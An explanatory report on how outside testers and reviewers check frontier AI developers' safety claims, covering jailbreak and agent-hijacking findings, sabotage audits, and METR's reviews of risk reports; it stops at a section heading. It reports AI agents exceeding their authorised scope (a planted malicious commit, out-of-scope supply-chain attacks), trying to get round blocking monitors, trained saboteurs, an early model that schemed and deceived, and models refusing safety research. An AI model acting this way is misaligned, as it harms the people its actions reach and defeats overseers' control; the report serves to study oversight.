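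An Anthropic experiment suggests why records of internal use could matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. One of the researchers tried to pick out the three from a set of five, using about 2,100 test conversations that an AI auditor had generated with each model. He classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's summaries and scores pointed to only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence in individual ones.

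The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on tasks unconnected with Anthropic. The researchers concluded that it should be difficult to tell them from the harmless models without realistic examples of the company's work. The researchers had such examples, but an outsider with only the weights would not. These particular models also did some damage in unrelated programming tasks, so an outsider might have caught them anyway. But if a model sabotaged only its developer's own projects, an outsider would have to guess what those projects looked like before any of the tools could help.

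## What have outside testers found in closed models that the developer had missed?

An outside tester's discovery improves detection only if the developer didn't know about the flaw and wouldn't soon have found it anyway. Usually only the developer can say what it already knew, so the clearest cases are serious flaws in released products, which got past whatever testing the developer did before release.

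### Government testers in 2025

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws of this kind in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked before they attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a skilled attacker could in some circumstances have used the flaws to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

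CAISI's team nearly dismissed the flaws because it thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It changed its mind only after combining conventional computer security with methods for attacking AI models. A team with only one of those skills might have reported the flaws as two minor bugs. Nielsen's "double experts" had a similar advantage in finding usability problems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 to test the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

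The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the models that flag harmful messages. OpenAI also fixed several mistakes in the product's configuration that had let harmful material in or out without triggering any check.

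It is harder to say how many of these flaws OpenAI had missed. Some were in prototypes, and OpenAI's own staff might have caught them before release. OpenAI also mentions that other testers spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards, but does not say whether they found any of the same flaws. AISI had help that a criminal would lack, so some of the failures would have been much harder for a real attacker to find. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a general way round them took sophisticated methods and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

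Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI similar access over about a year, mainly to test the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found "a range of vulnerabilities" before and after release. It doesn't give a total but describes several universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to one of them, because blocking only that method would have left the underlying weakness in place.

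There are two reasons to think many of these findings were new to Anthropic. It had given the testers a record of vulnerabilities it already knew about, so they could avoid reporting them again. And a company is unlikely to redesign a defence because of a problem it had already considered and accepted.

Anthropic also says that public bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while small expert teams are better at finding complex flaws. This fits the evidence from ordinary software, but Anthropic gives no figures for how much each group found.

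The companies published these accounts on the same day and chose the examples in them. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access. NIST (2025) credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details, so the public has the testers' general endorsement but relies mostly on the developers to describe what the testers found.

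By December 2025, AISI had found some way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. When testers always succeed, the time they need is more informative about a particular model than the fact that they succeeded. It doesn't measure how much the developers had missed, though, because a developer can know that some jailbreak probably exists without knowing what it is.

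### Apollo's advice and the exchange between rivals

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. That version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published the results in May 2025. It said it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests of early versions, and it released a later version that it judged to be better behaved.

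By Anthropic's account, Apollo confirmed a problem the company had already noticed. Apollo's advice may still have made Anthropic take the problem more seriously. It probably did more for credibility, because the public learned that an outside group had judged a version of the model unfit for use. But Apollo's judgment applied only to the early version, and the evidence that the released version was better came mainly from Anthropic.

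OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models that summer and published the results in August. Each company ran its own safety tests through the other's programming interface, with some outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to go along with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in the meantime, was better in several areas where its older models had done poorly.

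A rival has staff and computing power that few other outsiders can match, and a commercial reason to look hard for flaws. But each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have made both more polite. The published results compare the models with one another but don't show how many of the weaknesses were new to the model's developer.

### The 2026 tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

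During routine tests of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. The models' task was to break into simulated networks. AISI had given them live internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI says the other two involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

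AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". Anthropic said failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external tests of hacking ability and tightened its containment and monitoring. In a later Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour.

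Unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, so finding them depended heavily on the number of runs. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after ten would have had a more than 40% chance of seeing none.

AISI later looked for this sort of behaviour deliberately, in a simulation that put no live systems at risk. Before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, AISI tested it with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model went outside the scope of its task and completed a supply-chain attack, which involves putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. The model still did this occasionally after AISI reworded the task to allow only a list of local systems.

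OpenAI's own tests pointed the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the company's figures support this:

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in a hacking test | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a monitor that had blocked its command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
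| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in workplace software | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed an off-limits supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first and last tests in the table probably differ because each organisation had learned from a different accident. OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, using the same kind of difficult problem. AISI's simulation closely resembled the attack on the open-source project during AISI's own tests. Astra never attacked the targets that OpenAI had planted, but it often carried out the attack that AISI was looking for, and differences like this make a second reviewer useful.

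In a clarification to the system card on 9 September, OpenAI warned that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Almost three weeks later, AISI published its result, which showed one setting where the model did not respect a restriction.

There are reasons not to read the result as a simple reversal of OpenAI's ranking:

- **Ability.** Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would complete more of the attacks it began even if it began no more of them. This is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also reported more unauthorised activity of other kinds.
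- **Permission.** Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. A firm refusal might have produced a lower rate.
- **Evaluation awareness.** The model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results.
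- **Safeguards.** OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block such attacks, so the rate describes the model's tendencies and not what an ordinary customer would see.

Even so, AISI found a type of failure that had become more common in a model whose developer reported improvement on several related measures. This is the strongest public example of an outside tester adding something important to a frontier developer's understanding of its own model. The example is weaker because OpenAI has not said whether its staff had seen the behaviour before AISI did.

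AISI's other main result on Astra, from December 2026, confirmed OpenAI's September rating of Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The rating meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in all 11 completed runs, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

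The result therefore adds more to credibility than to detection, and it has large qualifications. No security staff were watching the network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in AISI's set-up that let the models reach internal services earlier than intended. Outside testers can underestimate a model too. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* quotes AISI's chief executive as saying he had expected the test to last much longer before a model beat it.

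Another outside test of Astra seemed more reassuring. The security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's mistake made its network easier to attack. The time allowed for each attempt could also matter. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures.

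### Why the published record is selective

These cases show that outside testers can find things that developers miss, but not how often, because nobody publishes a list of all the reviews that took place. Suppose outsiders carry out 60 reviews, and 15 of them find a serious new flaw. If all 15 become public but only five of the 45 clean reviews do, 75% of the public reviews will have found a flaw, compared with 25% of all reviews.

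Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because a developer may be willing to publish a flaw it has already fixed but not one that it can't fix or that would delay a release. OpenAI has published part of its standard contract for outside assessors, which treats findings made with an unreleased model as confidential and requires the company's approval before publication. METR (2026) disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. If clean reviews and embarrassing ones both tend to stay private, the published cases could overstate or understate what outsiders usually find.

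Outside testers do publish some results that show no problem. In April 2026, AISI reported on whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, according to Nexairi, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research. A government institute has less reason than a company to withhold such results, but even AISI does not publish every test it runs.

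A rushed review that finds nothing provides little assurance. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. According to a voluntary standard for such reviews, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time available. A count of reviews that found nothing would need to separate thorough reviews from rushed ones.

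Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although AISI had been able to test Mythos 5. Ticong's report cites people who told the Financial Times that this decision caused concern within the British government. Without a test there is no finding to publish, and readers can easily mistake that for a test that found nothing.

The public also knows less about the fixes than about the flaws. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two outside researchers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in summer 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the gaps, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

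### What data would give a rate

The first requirement is a register of every review, entered before testing begins. Each entry would give the model version, the reviewers' planned questions, their access and the time they had. The reviewers would later add their findings, even if they found nothing. Details of dangerous flaws could stay private, since only their number and severity are needed for a count. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason, since trials with disappointing results otherwise tend to go unreported.

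A register would give the share of reviews that found a serious flaw, but not the share that found one the developer had missed. To measure that, the developer would have to list the flaws it already knew about before seeing the reviewers' results. It could publish a hash of the list, as Anthropic does with its software vulnerabilities, so that later additions could be detected. Someone independent would then have to compare the list with the reviewers' findings.

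Suppose a developer has listed 30 serious flaws and outside reviewers find ten, six of which are already on the list. The review has added four. The overlap also suggests that the developer knew about roughly 60% of the flaws that reviewers like these can find. That would put the total at about 50 and leave about 16 that nobody has found. As with any estimate from overlapping lists, the real number could be much higher if some flaws are hard for anyone to find.

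The developer might have found the four new flaws later without help. To test this, an independent body could hold back the reviewers' report for two weeks while the developer continued testing. If the developer found one of the four in that time, at most three would count as flaws it would have missed without the review. Holding back the report would be reasonable only for a model nobody was using yet, since otherwise the delay would leave people exposed to a known flaw.

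Developers and regulators also need to know what the same effort could have achieved elsewhere. An outside review that finds three serious new flaws in 500 hours finds 0.6 per 100 hours. If the developer's own staff would find 0.2 per 100 additional hours at that stage, outside review is the better use of time, even if the staff found flaws much faster at the beginning. The comparison should use flaws of similar severity. Otherwise, a reviewer who reports many trivial problems will appear more productive than one who finds a single flaw that would have allowed a serious attack.

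## Do a developer's test scores and risk arguments hold up when others check them?

A test score depends on the set-up as well as the model, so an accurate score can still mislead. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by experiment. People can solve all of them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

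Both scores are correct, but they support different claims. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates" the test is fair if it means the model can solve almost every puzzle with OpenAI's best tools. Anyone comparing Astra with another company's model needs the 62.7% score, because the higher one partly measures OpenAI's harness. For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score would usually matter more, since a capable attacker would also look for the best tools. The foundation didn't find an error in OpenAI's claim, but publishing both scores made the claim much harder to misread.

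### Mistakes in the tests

Sometimes the test itself contains errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch published an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The update reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43, so scores on the new version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, are not directly comparable with scores on the old one.

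SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix 500 real bugs in open-source software by running tests on each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September.

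The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the 362 problems outside the audit may also be faulty. Adding 16 points to an old score would not correct it, because faulty tests lower a model's score, having seen the answers raises it, and the size of each effect differs from model to model.

People tend to notice errors in a test's answer key only once models become good at the test. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of 100 questions. A weak model that can solve 5% of the questions will have about 95 answers marked wrong, of which probably at most one is actually correct. A strong model that can solve 95% will have about 14 or 15 marked wrong, of which 9 or 10 are actually correct. Someone who looks through the strong model's failures will soon see that something is wrong with the test, but the same errors are easy to miss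 among the weak model's many real mistakes.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for mistakes that lowered its models' scores. It had less reason to look for tests that accept bad fixes, and an audit of problems that models fail would rarely find such tests. But OpenAI also reported that models had seen some of the answers, which makes high scores, including its own, less impressive. An audit by a developer can be good evidence if outsiders can check it. The SWE-bench problems are public, so a programmer who doubts OpenAI's verdict on a problem can check whether a correct fix passes the tests.

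### METR's first three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is harder to check than a test score because a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the developer left anything out. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest public series of such checks.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Its general argument was that the models were unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic also examined nine specific ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

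METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and samples of the company's test data. It interviewed staff and asked follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and with its assessment of each of the nine routes to disaster.

METR disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had treated Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. METR's main objection was to the idea that Opus 4 would have revealed any bad motives it had. Anthropic's evidence suggested that the model needed to reason in writing to do something complicated, and people could read that writing.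 But METR thought a simple bad motive might affect the model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, so the objection lowered its confidence only slightly.

Much of the review's effect came before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of those 12 were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original 23, many of them because Anthropic improved its report. Readers of the finished report can't see most of the mistakes that METR helped remove.

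METR changed its approach in March 2026, publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and a revised version it received on 3 March. METR advised people to read its review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had written before METR's comments could improve it.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

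The third review, from May 2026, was the most critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by taking over R&D in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's other main criticism was that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

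A single missing answer can matter in a small survey. If a company asks ten researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, and nine say no and one doesn't answer, reporting ten noes hides the only person who might have said yes. Even ten real noes would be fairly weak evidence. If 10% of the company's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time.

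METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the necessary work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research in the months since its release.

A weak argument for a correct conclusion is still a problem, because the developer may reuse the argument for its next model. For example, a survey that can't distinguish a model that is nearly able to replace researchers from one that is far from able to will be just as reassuring about the more capable model.

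Both 2026 reviews also relied on evidence that Anthropic could not have had when it released Opus 4.6. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR could reasonably use this evidence, but it came too late to justify the release. Such evidence would also be unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally, and by the summer Anthropic had such a model.

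### The same question for four companies

Reviews of one company's reports can't show whether other companies have the same weaknesses. In February and March 2026, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether the AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR examined whether the agents could do harm, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

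METR drew this conclusion about the industry as a whole from evidence that no single developer had. No company had published the conclusion for METR to check. The assessment also covered the models that companies were using at the time, whether or not they planned to release them, so it addressed a danger that a system card published at release can miss.

The report gives little information about which company is safest, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. If three of the companies monitored nearly everything their agents did and the fourth monitored very little, the general conclusion might be the same as if all four did an average amount of monitoring. But a regulator deciding which company to inspect first would need to know which one monitored so little.

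METR disclosed other compromises. Any company could have left the pilot without the public being told, so readers can't tell whether there were originally four participants or five. If companies with worrying results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was. METR also said that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected which redactions it challenged. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stood by its conclusions. It said these did not depend on important redacted information, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

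### The public and private versions of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misbehaviour in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

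The report also dealt with the danger that METR had said was missing in May. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, new dangers could appear faster than people can prepare for them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic's public position that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was slightly below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators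 implied an acceleration of 1.97.

Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with its best guess, but would also have been true of a figure of 1.3. Readers could not tell that the estimate was very close to two or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

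This is the clearest case in the series of a reviewer telling the public something that the developer's report had left out. The reviewer needed access to the private version to do this. Someone with only the public report could have criticised its reasoning, but could not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

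Over the four reviews, METR got Anthropic to correct some mistakes, rejected several of its arguments and questioned its position on one threshold, but never disputed its overall conclusion about the level of risk. This repeated agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because the same organisation did all four reviews and got much of its evidence from Anthropic, so a blind spot in one could easily carry over to the next. However, METR publicly wrote in May that the evidence in Anthropic's report would probably not have persuaded it, and its willingness to say so makes its agreement more believable.

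### How fast was Anthropic speeding up?

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes METR's report at length, says Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, records of spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer them. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for those models, and its independent contribution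 was its analysis of them.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Measure | Figure |
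|---|---|
| One of Anthropic's leading indicators, calculated by METR from the private August report | 1.97 |
| Rise in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Staff's informal estimates of their own productivity with AI, October 2026 | about 12 |

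Brinsa explains that the confidence interval allows for error in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how the index spaces tasks along a scale of difficulty. If a new model solves some tasks that its predecessor failed, the gain in its score depends on how much harder those tasks are assumed to be, which nobody can measure directly. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

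Anthropic may also have made unusually slow progress before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a speed-up. If its normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured for that period, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Scores from the unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. The released models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. According to thezvi, including more of the recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Outsiders could not have done this calculation because they did not have those models' scores.

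METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence, some of which it could not publish. Most of the METR staff on the project came to think that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks with easily graded results. They were less sure about more open-ended work. The investigation seems to have changed some minds at METR, since thezvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

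The staff's estimate of 12 comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments will produce nothing useful.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR believed AI accounted for most of the speed-up, and Brinsa reports METR's subjective estimate of the share as roughly 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

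Anthropic's public claim in August was about how much faster research went with AI than without it, whereas METR's figure of about two compares Anthropic's current rate of progress with an earlier one, whatever the cause. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. The additional help from AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. This calculation leaves out the help AI was already giving in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number.

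METR's October estimate therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's August sentence was false. What Anthropic wrote in the private version is better evidence that the public report understated the acceleration.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and might well have changed again with more time. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't judge the finding that matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

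### The evidence that readers can't see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

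In October 2025, Anthropic made fairly small redactions to its first sabotage report and marked each one in the text. METR compared the full and redacted versions and judged that the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's. It also persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some of what it had removed. Readers could see most of the argument and had METR's assurance that the rest was unimportant or reasonably withheld. In November 2026, by contrast, METR told readers that the missing evidence was important, and it did not endorse Anthropic's reasons for removing it.

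Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

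If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a detailed account of how to speed it up could do real harm. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold those details, and outsiders can't tell which redactions protect the public and which mainly protect the company's lead. An overall estimate of how much faster a process has become would usually help competitors much less than a description of how the company sped it up.

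The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Another expert could reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same material, so readers lose more by not seeing it than they would if the evidence were clear.

McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up within weeks, including how the company measured up against its safety policy. The analysis may settle some factual questions, but Anthropic will again decide what to include. Another outside team with the same access could test METR's interpretation under the same confidentiality rules, without revealing anything new to competitors.

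## How far does a reviewer's access decide what a review can establish?

METR could tell the public about Anthropic's private doubts only because it had read the private report. Other findings may require access to a model's internal computations, an earlier version of the model, or the employee who decided to drop a test.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made an influential argument for deeper access in a 2024 paper. Apollo Research, which took part in the research, summarises the main idea in a note titled *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box tests can show what a model does, while white-box methods can help explain why, which gives more confidence in a claim that the model is safe. For example, a model that gives no useful answer to a question about nerve agents is fairly safe in this respect if it doesn't know the answer. But if it has only learned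 to refuse, someone who finds a jailbreak may still get the answer.

Access to a model's internals doesn't always help a reviewer. In *AuditBench*, tools that read those internals did better than ordinary chat only on the easiest models. The access a reviewer needs therefore depends on the claim being checked.

### The model, the information and the time

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to fill the gap. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and they propose three levels:

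| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the internals | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

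Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They expect the match to change over time.

Even black-box access varies in how much it lets a reviewer test. Filters and request limits may block an outsider who tests the public version of a model, and the outsider can't tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal. A developer can remove these obstacles by switching off the filters or supplying a version trained to answer everything, without revealing anything about the model's internals.

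Grey-box access can make tests much more precise, for example by showing the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model answers a dangerous yes-or-no question with "yes" 2% of the time. A tester who sees only the answers has a 13% chance of never seeing a "yes" in 100 tries, while one who sees the probabilities can find the 2% by asking once.

Reviewers who know which tests the developer has run and how its safeguards work can look for gaps instead of repeating its work. With enough time, they can also design tests for the particular model, fix mistakes and rerun tests that gave surprising results. A rushed reviewer may mistake a fault in the test for a dangerous ability. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

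### One claim at each level

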